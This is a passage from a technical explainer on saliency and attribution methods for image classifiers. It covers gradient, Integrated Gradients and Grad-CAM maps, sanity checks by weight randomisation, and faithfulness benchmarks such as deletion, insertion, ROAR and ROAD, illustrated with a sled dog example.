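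ViT Shapley, by Covert, Kim and Lee, applies the same approach to vision transformers and gives each image patch a value. It first fine-tunes the classifier on images with missing patches, which requires access to the weights. A user without that access would have to explain a surrogate model instead.

A trained explainer doesn't query the model when it explains an image, so further queries can't reduce its error on that image. It may also be inaccurate on images unlike those in its training set. This can be checked directly by running a sampling method on a few of the new images and comparing the estimates.

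### Estimation error and faithfulness

The discussion above covers only how far an estimate is from the exact Shapley value. Even the exact value may be a poor guide to what the model relied on, and more sampling cannot correct that. Musco and Witter therefore claim only to estimate Shapley values for a value function that someone else has already chosen.

In the earlier example, black filling lowered the harness's exact Shapley value from 0.217 to 0.15. With that filling, 100 random orders estimate the value with a standard error of about 0.008, and 10,000 orders reduce this to 0.0008, but both estimates centre on 0.15. The exact values under the two fillings differ by 0.067, more than eight times the standard error at 100 orders, so using the remaining queries to sample more orders addresses the smaller problem.

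Benchmarks of estimators can't detect distortions caused by the filling. In the test on the vision transformer, Fumagalli and colleagues calculated the exact Shapley values with the same filling that the estimators used. If the filling distorted the model's outputs, it affected both calculations equally, and an estimator could still have zero error.

The Shapley value may be especially prone to missingness bias, because it gives nearly blank pictures as much influence as nearly complete ones. When an image is divided into 64 regions, a quarter of KernelSHAP's samples keep five or fewer. The model's scores for such pictures may depend more on what fills the masked regions than on the few regions that remain. Leverage SHAP queries fewer of these pictures, but it reweights its samples to estimate the same Shapley values, so its estimates inherit any bias in those values.

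Repeating the calculation with a new random sample shows how large the estimation error is. Changing the baseline shows how much the map depends on what fills the masked regions, though maps from different baselines can agree without being faithful.

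## Gradient and activation saliency

A user with access to a model's internals can simultaneously calculate how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel or in each output of an inner layer. Most gradient and activation methods need far fewer passes through the model than masking, but they don't directly measure the effect of removing a region.

### The input gradient

If a class score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate it by a linear function for images I close to the photograph x:

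f(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂f/∂I at I = x

The list of weights w is the input gradient. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when one colour value changes slightly and the others stay the same. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, calculates every entry in one pass from the output back to the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so someone who can only query the model would need more than 150,000 forward passes to estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time.

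Simonyan and colleagues score each pixel by the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels, so their map shows how strongly the class score depends on a pixel but not in which direction. They differentiate the raw class score instead of the probability, which can also rise because other classes' scores fall. Black-box interfaces usually return probabilities, so a masking map and a gradient map of the same photograph may explain slightly different quantities.

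The input gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which is different from how much the pixel contributes. Suppose a score is 2a + b, where pixel a has a brightness of 0.1 and pixel b a brightness of 0.9. The score is more sensitive to a, but a contributes only 0.2 and b contributes 0.9. For a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the input gives each pixel's contribution. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warn in *SmoothGrad* that this product has side effects. If black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background can never appear in the map. An edge in the photograph can also produce an edge in the map where the gradient has none.

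The gradient can be zero for a feature that the whole score depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although raising x from 0 to 2 produced the entire score. This is called saturation, and the score may be similarly flat around a photograph with plenty of evidence for its class.

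*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* objects that gradient and activation methods don't directly measure the causal relationship between regions and outputs. The input gradient correctly gives the effect of an infinitesimal change to the image, but removing a region, such as a harness, is a large change.

### SmoothGrad and its link to LIME

Raw gradient maps often look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the speckle may accurately describe the network, but they suspect that the gradient fluctuates too fast to be informative. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. Similarly, the function f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope swings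 between −9 and 11.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

SG(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∇f(x + g_k)

Each g_k is random Gaussian noise. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 brings the average slope to almost exactly 1. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues suggest noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples.

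The smoothed maps were judged by eye, on a random sample of 200 images, to be more coherent than plain gradients. Visual coherence isn't evidence of faithfulness. A smoothed map describes the network's average response to noisy photographs, which may differ from its response to clean ones.

SmoothGrad has a close black-box counterpart. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, define C-LIME, a continuous form of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to every input value, queries the model and fits a linear function to the scores. They prove that with unlimited samples and the same noise, C-LIME and SmoothGrad give identical results. If the noise is independent for each input and has standard deviation σ, both give input i the value

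cov(f(a), a_i) / σ²

where a is a random noisy copy of the image. For C-LIME, this is the usual formula for the slope of a fitted line, the covariance divided by the variance of the input. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, a theorem that equates a function's average slope under Gaussian noise with the same ratio.

In principle, then, someone who can only send queries can estimate a SmoothGrad map, but this would probably take many more queries than gradient evaluations, because a query returns only one number while a gradient contains one for every input. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a sample size growing with log d is sufficient for SmoothGrad, and one growing with d · log d for C-LIME, where d is the number of inputs. In their experiments, which included online shopping and financial data, both methods needed far fewer samples than these bounds, and SmoothGrad converged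 faster.

They also prove that both methods are stable in expectation. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, the maps of two images differ by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between the images, so more noise makes the maps more stable.

The theorem doesn't cover LIME as people normally use it on photographs, because C-LIME varies every input value continuously instead of switching superpixels on and off, and it weights all samples equally.

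### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. It adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x₀ to the photograph x. Input i receives

IG_i = (x_i − x₀_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + t · (x − x₀))/∂x_i dt

The image is the baseline at t = 0 and the photograph at t = 1. With a black baseline, the images in between are darker copies of the photograph. In the saturation example, the function's slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

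The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x₀), a property called completeness, which corresponds to the efficiency axiom for Shapley values. Software approximates the integral by averaging gradients at a limited number of points, so completeness can be used to check the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of f(x) − f(x₀), and they advise adding points if it is further off.

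For integrated gradients, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image. A pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of 0 whatever the network does, so a black harness would be missing from the map. Masking with black would also miss the harness, because its pixels wouldn't change.

Other paths from the baseline to the photograph would also satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles and values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove four replacement results, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method in a given class that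 satisfies certain axioms. One result uses linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and symmetric monotonicity. As with Baseline Shapley, the attributions depend on the baseline.

Economists call the same formula the Aumann–Shapley method, after a 1974 book, and use it to divide the cost of a joint project. Suppose each participant's demand is split into tiny units, and all the units arrive in random order. At any moment, about the same share of each participant's demand has arrived, so the demands follow a straight line from zero to their full amounts. Integrated Gradients is therefore a kind of Shapley value whose players are tiny fractions of each input rather than whole inputs.

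### Partly masked regions

The sled dog example shows how gradients relate to occlusion and Shapley values. Let h, b and n be the mask strengths of the head, body and harness, where 0 means removed and 1 means fully visible. The eight scores cover only the cases in which every strength is 0 or 1. The multilinear extension V fills in the rest by treating each strength as the probability of keeping that region and taking the average score:

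V(h, b, n) = 0.6h + 0.5b + 0.1n − 0.5hb + 0.2hn + 0.1bn − 0.1hbn

The coefficients are the Harsanyi dividends from the discussion of Shapley values. The slope for the head is

∂V/∂h = 0.6 − 0.5b + 0.2n − 0.1bn

For the complete picture, where every strength is 1, this slope is 0.2. The slopes for the body and harness are 0 and 0.3. These match the occlusion scores because V is linear in each strength separately, so each slope equals the full drop in V when that region is removed.

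If all three strengths rise together from 0 to 1, the head's slope at strength t is 0.6 − 0.3t − 0.1t². The integral of this slope from 0 to 1 is 0.6 − 0.15 − 0.033 = 0.417, which is the head's Shapley value. The two are equal because a random order is equivalent to giving each region a random arrival time between 0 and 1. When the head arrives at time t, each other region has already arrived with probability t.

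| Where the gradient of V is taken | Head | Body | Harness | Same result as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete picture | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | Occlusion |
| All strengths at one half | 0.425 | 0.275 | 0.225 | Linear fit with equal weights |
| Average along the path from 0 to 1 | 0.417 | 0.267 | 0.217 | Shapley value |

In this example, the completeness check compares the sum of the attributions with 0.9. Averaging the slopes at four evenly spaced points (¼, ½, ¾ and 1) gives a sum of 0.81, and using 20 points gives 0.88.

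A real network's scores for images between the baseline and the photograph don't follow V. When all strengths are one half, V is the average score of eight pictures in which every region is either intact or removed. At the same point, Integrated Gradients gives the network a single picture, which is at half brightness if the baseline is black. The network might recognise a dog at a tenth of full brightness or only at nine tenths, and the attributions depend on its gradients along the way. They still sum to 0.9, but they needn't equal the Shapley values. A saturated network could also have a gradient near zero at the photograph even though removing the head lowers the score by 0.2.

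Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of such a disagreement. Their function is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Changing either variable alone leaves the function at 0, and changing both raises it to 1, so the Shapley value gives each variable ½. Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

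These differences disappear for a linear model, because removing a superpixel changes the score by the same amount whatever else is visible. That amount equals the sum of Integrated Gradients over the superpixel's pixels if the baseline has the same values as the filling. Garreau and Mardaoui, who studied LIME on linear models and simple shape detectors, conclude that LIME's explanations are similar to such sums. The similarity is probably weaker for a deep network in which image regions interact strongly.

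### Grad-CAM and other activation methods

*Grad-CAM* works on the last convolutional layer of a network. This layer outputs a stack of feature maps, which are small grids recording how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. If A_k is feature map k and Z is the number of positions in it, the method has three steps:

1. Run the image through the network and calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in the feature maps.
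2. Average these gradients over each feature map to get its weight, α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂f/∂A_k(i, j).
3. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative results to zero, L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A_k).

Suppose the layer has only two feature maps. One responds to fur and has the values 2 at the head, 1 at the body and 0 at the harness. The other responds to straps and has the values 0, 0 and 3 in the same places. With weights of 0.3 for fur and 0.1 for straps, the head scores 0.6 and the body and harness 0.3 each. If the weight for straps were −0.1, the harness would score −0.3, which the last step turns into 0. The map therefore can't show that a region counts against the class.

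A Grad-CAM map needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass. For VGG16, the map has 14 by 14 cells, each 16 pixels wide when the map is enlarged to 224 pixels. In the paper's example of a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM's maps closely resemble occlusion maps but take a small fraction of the computation. But Grad-CAM computes its weights as if the rest of the network were linear, so saturation can distort them too. Gu and colleagues warn that white-box methods are often sensitive to the choice of layer and baseline.

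Score-CAM also combines feature maps but doesn't use gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, uses it as a soft mask and bases the map's weight on the model's score for the masked image. This still requires access to the activations, and it takes one forward pass per feature map, or 512 passes for VGG16's last convolutional layer.

Transformers need a different saliency method because they pass information among patches through attention. Grad-ECLIP (2024) is one such method for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Grad-ECLIP weights the features of each image patch by the gradient of the match score and by how much the patch contributes to the image's summary token.

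| Method | Internals needed | Passes for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Gradient at the pixels | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad | Gradient at the pixels | About 50 forward, 50 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient at the pixels | 20 to 300 forward, as many backward |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients at one layer | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |
| Score-CAM | Activations at one layer | 1 forward for each feature map, plus a few |
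| Grad-ECLIP | Attention features and their gradients | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |

### Testing whether a map depends on the model

Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee that a map depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by destroying what networks had learned and checking whether the maps changed. Besides the methods above, they tested Guided Backpropagation, which computes the input gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

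The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer or block at a time from the output back, until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 stages. A variant randomised a single layer and left the others intact. Both versions compared each new map with the original using several measures, including the rank correlation between pixel scores, with and without their signs.

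For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the pictures. A map that explains how images relate to labels should therefore differ between this network and one trained on the true labels.

| Method | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels |
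|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed, but still marked most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM also hardly changed when the weights were random. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random if signs were included, but stayed high with absolute values. A person could still make out the photographed bird in the absolute-value saliency map.

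Adebayo and colleagues trace this to the multiplication by the input. Random numbers multiplied by a picture still look like the picture, especially if most of the picture is black. Several other methods approximate the same product. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back through the network under its own rules. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of it equals gradient times input on ReLU networks without bias terms.

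Even a plain gradient can trace outlines when the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLU and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter outputs are positive. That pattern is constant in a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map resembles the output of a classical edge detector, which uses no model.

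Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The edges of lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. They may be right, but a map from the same network with random weights would show how much of the pattern comes from the photograph and the architecture.

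### Criticism of the randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the weight test's results depend on the images. In an ordinary photograph of one object, a trained and a random network may both produce maps that highlight the object, because there is little else to highlight. The paper's experiments therefore used pictures with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. The paper concludes that these results give no reason to prefer either method.

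The criticism shows that a method can fail the original test and still be sensitive to the model in some settings. But the original finding still holds, since Guided Backpropagation's maps of ordinary photographs hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. Anyone looking for errors in a network that classifies ordinary photographs still has reason to be wary of the method. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, treats the tests as a check that other measures can't replace, because methods that fail the tests can score well on those measures.

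### Why black-box methods pass

A black-box method calculates its map only from the model's scores for the images it submits, so randomising the weights changes the map by changing those scores. In the sled dog example, an untrained network with a thousand classes might give "sled dog" a score of about 0.001 whichever regions are visible, so every region's occlusion score would be close to zero. If all the scores stayed the same, the map would too, which would be correct because the model's behaviour on the tested images would not have changed.

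The input gradient and Integrated Gradients also depend only on the function that the network computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. Layer-wise relevance propagation lacks it because its rules depend on how the network is built.

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which presents a Shapley-based method, randomised all the weights of a small network trained on synthetic images. Every method it compared passed the test, because their maps degraded completely.

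A black-box map can still look much the same after randomisation. LIME colours whole superpixels, whose borders follow the outlines in the photograph regardless of the model. Image similarity between the maps before and after randomisation may therefore be high even when the ranking of regions has changed.

Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that used the model's scores to seed a random number generator and coloured the regions at random would pass easily, because its maps would change completely with every new set of weights. The test also can't detect a bad filling, because the scores of masked images depend on the weights whatever covers the removed regions.

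Researchers sometimes conclude more from the test than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its model layer by layer, found little similarity between the old and new maps, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Zhang and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own stricter test on hand-built networks. A method that passes on one such network may still fail on another, so the test can disprove that a method is faithful for all models of that kind but can't prove it.

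## What faithfulness means and how it is tested

Neither the randomisation tests nor axioms can establish that a map is faithful. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that a useless map, which gives every pixel the same score, satisfies several proposed axioms, including implementation invariance. Researchers therefore have to measure faithfulness on a particular model and dataset.

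*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines an attribution as faithful, for a chosen set of interventions, if it meets two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict how each intervention changes the output, within a stated tolerance. Validity means that training prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. The paper comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds language models to meet this definition, but the conditions also make sense for image regions.

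The vision transformer that kept making sensible predictions when Jain and colleagues dropped its tokens would fail their strict version of validity, because its training never included missing patches. For images, it may be enough to meet the looser condition that the model's response depends on what remains of the picture and not on the mask.

How well attribution scores agree with the model depends on which interventions are tested. In the sled dog example, occlusion's scores exactly predict the effect of hiding any one region, but they put the effect of hiding the head and body together at 0.2 instead of 0.8. The Shapley values are wrong for every region hidden alone, but their largest error across all possible combinations is 0.27, compared with 0.6 for occlusion. Occlusion is therefore more faithful when only one region is hidden, while the Shapley values are more faithful when any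 combination may be hidden and faithfulness is judged by the largest error.

### A map that highlights the road

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with three other qualities. A map is plausible if it marks what a person would mark, stable if it changes little when the image or the random sample changes slightly, and useful if it helps someone with a task.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "car" and the map highlights the road. The map isn't plausible. It may be stable, but that doesn't make it correct, because a method can mark the wrong region every time. If the map is faithful, it would be useful to a developer looking for shortcuts in the model, but not to someone who wants to crop the car out of the picture.

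Suppose an attribution map for "car" highlights the road. The map is faithful if the model's score for "car" depends on the road. Blacking out the road might lower the score from 0.9 to 0.4, but the black patch itself could cause that drop. To check, one can black out an equally large patch of sky and, separately, repaint the road as grass. If the black sky also lowers the score to 0.4 and the grass leaves it at 0.88, the model is probably reacting to the black patch and the map is misleading. If the black sky changes nothing and the grass lowers the score to 0.45, the map is probably faithful, even if it looks odd. Grass might still count as evidence against "car", so it is worth trying more than one replacement.

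### Deletion and insertion

The most common tests remove or reveal pixels in the order given by the map. They descend from pixel flipping, which removes pixels from the most to the least relevant and records how the output changes. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the versions now known as deletion and insertion. Deletion works as follows:

1. Run the model on the photograph and record the score for the chosen class.
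2. Turn the N most important remaining pixels black.
3. Run the model again and record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the whole picture is black.
5. Plot the score against the share of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means removing the supposedly important pixels quickly lowered the score. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the N most important pixels at each step until the original is back. For insertion, a large area is good. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and N = 224, either test takes 225 forward passes.

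Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred image because, on a plain canvas, an oval patch of restored pixels might look like a balloon to the classifier. Blur removes most of the fine detail without creating such sharp edges, and it gave higher insertion scores for every method. Deletion is meant to make the classifier fail as quickly as possible. Blurring a small region doesn't achieve this, because a good classifier can often infer the missing detail from the surroundings and from what survives the blur. They therefore filled deleted pixels with a constant colour, which removes more of the evidence but creates the sharp edges they avoided in insertion.

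The sled dog picture has only three regions, so the mean score over the three steps can replace the area. For simplicity, both tests use the neutral filling. The Shapley values rank the head first, then the body and then the harness. Revealing the regions in that order gives scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.70. Removing them in the same order gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.27.

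| Source of the order | Order | Mean insertion (higher is better) | Mean deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | head, body, harness | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion | harness, head, body | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| LIME, default weights | head, harness, body | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The Shapley order beats the occlusion order on both tests, but LIME's order has the best insertion score of the three and the worst deletion score. The head and harness together are enough for a score of 0.9, so revealing them first is best for insertion. The head and body can partly replace each other, so removing both first makes the score fall fastest, which is best for deletion. No single order is best on both tests, because the harness and the body can't both come second.

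Both tests use only the order of the regions. A map that gave the head 0.88 and the other two regions about 0.01 each, with the body slightly higher, would get the same result as the Shapley values. The tests are therefore weaker than the definition above, which concerns the size of each effect. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) mentions complementary tests that remove a fixed number of features and compare the sum of their attributions with the actual drop.

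The area can also obscure the shape of the curve. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that in a pixel-flipping test, the curve for Integrated Gradients fell by far the fastest at first, then levelled off. It notes that occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation did not run into "such adversarial examples", which suggests that part of the early fall came from altered images that happened to fool the network. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) finds that both the lost information and the unfamiliar look of the altered images lower the score. A steep deletion curve is therefore not enough to show that the map identifies the evidence.

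### Other tests and the questions they answer

| Test | Question it answers | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Does the map's order quickly destroy or restore the score? | Queries |
| Remove and retrain (ROAR) | Can a new network learn the task without the marked pixels? | Training data and many training runs |
| ROAD | Does removal lower accuracy when the mask is hard to see? | Queries and a set of labelled images |
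| Single deletions after training with masks | Does the map rank regions by the effect of removing each one? | The ability to fine-tune the model |
| Planted evidence | Does the map find a cue whose role is known? | Control over the images or the model |
| Pointing game | Does the map's highest point fall on the object? | Boxes drawn by people |

#### Retraining on what is left

ROAR, from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), addresses the problem of unfamiliar masks by training new networks on masked images. It ranks the pixels of every image with the method under test, removes a fixed share of them, starting with the highest-ranked, and trains a new network on the result. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the new network could not get from the remaining ones. On artificial data with a ranking that put the useless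 features first, accuracy held until those features, 75% of the total, were gone and ROAR began removing the informative ones.

The benchmark repeats the training five times for each method and each share of removed pixels. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) repeated it only three times, but eight methods and five shares still required 120 training runs. That was too many to run on ImageNet, so the paper used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes.

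A more basic problem is that the final measurement does not use the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR provides more information about whether a method finds the key features of a dataset than about one particular model. Suppose the original classifier relies on dogs' heads and a map correctly marks them. A network trained on headless dogs may learn to recognise bodies, so its accuracy may hardly fall and the map would score poorly. The 2018 benchmark paper acknowledges that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is removed.

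The shape of the mask can also reveal the class. If a map marks exactly the pixels of the dog, removing them leaves a dog-shaped hole. The new network can learn to recognize this outline, so the map's precision keeps accuracy high.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues developed ROAD (Remove and Debias) in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* because earlier tests gave conflicting rankings and took a lot of computation. ROAD tests the original model without retraining it. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the mask harder to detect, but the resulting smooth patches are still unusual in a photograph. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD.

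#### Single deletions on a model trained with masks

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, fine-tune the model once to handle masked images and then use it to test every method. They divide each image into 16 patches and black out one patch in half of the training images. The patch is chosen at random, so the mask can't reveal the image's class. To test a method, they delete each patch in turn, record the drop in the raw class score and compute the rank correlation between these drops and the attribution map's total score for each patch.

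Fine-tuning could have produced a model that works differently from the original, so they compared the two. For ResNet-50, accuracy on complete images rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. When they deleted the patch whose removal did the most damage in each image, accuracy was 42% before fine-tuning and 54% after. The probability the model gave the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and a different network, VGG-16. The fine-tuned model therefore seems close to the original, though close outputs don't prove that it uses the same evidence.

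The choice of filling hardly affected how the methods ranked. When the researchers fine-tuned and tested with the same filling, the ranking from black patches had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the ranking from random noise and 0.96 with the ranking from blur. However, the test distinguished poorly between methods when it used 64 patches instead of 16, because most of them scored between 0 and 0.06.

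Deleting one patch at a time doesn't measure the combined effects of patches. If fine-tuning left the eight sled dog scores unchanged, occlusion would get a perfect correlation of 1, LIME's default order 0.5 and the Shapley order −0.5. Deletion, insertion and single deletions would then each rank a different one of the three methods first. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that any explanation simplifies the model and that no single level of simplification is correct.

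#### Planted evidence and the pointing game

Another approach is to build a test case with a known answer, as with the snow in the husky experiment or the hand-set weights in *AttributionLab*. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) instead uses computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed cleanly. A bird without a beak still looks natural for that dataset, with no black square in the image, and the change in the model's output shows how much the beak mattered.

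A result on artificial pictures may not hold for photographs. In the 2024 tests, a black baseline worked best for Integrated Gradients on the artificial birds, but a uniform random baseline worked best on ImageNet. Tomsett and colleagues also tried generating images from simple rules so that they would know the correct maps. This limited them to very simple models, and the results didn't match those they later got with more complex ones.

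The pointing game is the simplest test. It checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box drawn by a person around the object, and reports hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over the object categories. The rest of the map does not affect the score. Large objects are also easy to hit. If the box covers 60% of the picture, a random point lands inside it 60% of the time. Like other comparisons with hand-drawn boxes, the pointing game measures plausibility, so the map that correctly highlights the road counts as a miss.

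### Are masking methods marking their own work?

Masking methods and deletion tests both work by hiding parts of an image, which raises a suspicion of circularity. The argument runs as follows:

1. A masking method calculates its scores from the model's responses to masked images.
2. Deletion and insertion judge a map by the model's responses to masked images.
3. Some of those responses are errors that the mask itself causes.
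4. When the method and the test use similar masks, they share some of these errors.
5. Shared errors improve the map's result without telling anyone what the model relies on in the original picture.

If all five hold, a masking method has an unfair advantage over a gradient method, whose errors have a different source.

The sled dog example, where the black filling resembled a harness, shows how this could happen. Occlusion with black ranks the head above the harness, while occlusion with grey ranks the harness first. Even if the grey scores describe the model correctly, a single-deletion test that also uses black, on a model without special training, would give the black map a correlation of 1 and the grey map only 0.5.

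The reply is that faithfulness concerns the effects of interventions. Petsiuk and colleagues call deletion and insertion causal metrics, reasoning that removing the cause of a decision should change the decision. Madsen and colleagues' definition also requires a faithful attribution to predict the effects of interventions. A method that measures those effects ought to do well on a test of them.

This answers the complaint that the method and the test use the same operation, which is not a fault in itself. It doesn't answer the point about shared errors, which concerns validity. These errors don't always favour the masking method, however. In the removal test that Jain and colleagues ran on a ResNet-50, the errors obscured the differences between all the maps. Circularity is therefore a possible source of bias whose size depends on the model and on how the removed pixels are filled.

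Blücher and colleagues estimated how much Shapley values gain when they are calculated with the same filling for masked regions as the faithfulness test uses. On a standard ResNet-50 with 25 superpixels per image, they calculated Shapley values with several fillings and tested them all with one, a simple inpainting algorithm. On a combined measure on which a random order scores zero, Shapley values scored 0.47 when their filling matched the test's and 0.40 with the worst mismatch. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the best of the gradient-type methods they tried, scored 0.35. Matching the filling therefore accounted for more than half of the lead over that method, but not all.

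The difference of 0.07 probably understates the problem. Two fillings can look different and still cause some of the same errors, for instance because both leave visible borders, so switching fillings wouldn't remove the advantage a method gets from those errors. Testing on a model trained with masks is a stronger control. The overlap between method and test is greatest for methods that search for the order with the best insertion score, since they optimise the score used to evaluate them.

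### How far the tests agree

People need tests of faithfulness partly because different attribution methods produce conflicting maps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If the tests also give conflicting results, people can't use them to decide which map to believe.

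Tomsett and colleagues compared two faithfulness tests on one small network trained on CIFAR-10. They applied the tests to DeepSHAP, three methods based on gradients or relevance propagation, and an edge detector that does not use the network. One test removed the pixels ranked most relevant first, so a good method should make the network's output fall quickly. The other removed the least relevant pixels first, so the output should fall slowly. The two tests ranked the methods in opposite orders, and the edge detector was among the best when the least relevant pixels were removed first.

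Their explanation for that odd result is that edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing such an area with the dataset's average colour removes little information. Any map that traces outlines can therefore do well, whether or not it reflects the model. In the other test, replacing the pixels along an edge with the average colour only changes the edge's contrast, so a map that correctly marks edges may score too low.

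The fill colour also affected which method ranked first. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input ranked first with average colour, and DeepSHAP ranked first with random colours. A third test correlated each pixel's score with the effect of changing that pixel alone. Its results had a correlation of only 0 to 0.34 with those of the most-relevant-first test, depending on the method.

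Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether a test ranks the methods the same way from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. A method that ranks best on average may therefore rank lower on the image someone wants to understand. They stress that results from one model show what can go wrong but not how often.

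Blücher and colleagues varied the test more widely, using ImageNet photographs. They combined five fillings, four superpixel counts and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 versions of the benchmark, then ranked six gradient-type methods and a random order on each. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important regions first, and 23 when they removed the least important first. They point out that someone could promote almost any method by choosing a suitable version.

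Much of the disagreement comes from how quickly the score falls when regions are removed at random. If the filling makes the score collapse almost at once, every map gets a small deletion area, and a good map can do little better than chance. With the harshest fillings, the random order even beat established methods. If the score stays high whatever is removed, the test that removes the least important regions first has the same problem, because a random order already does nearly as well as possible. Of the design choices examined, the filling had the largest effect on how quickly the score fell under random removal.

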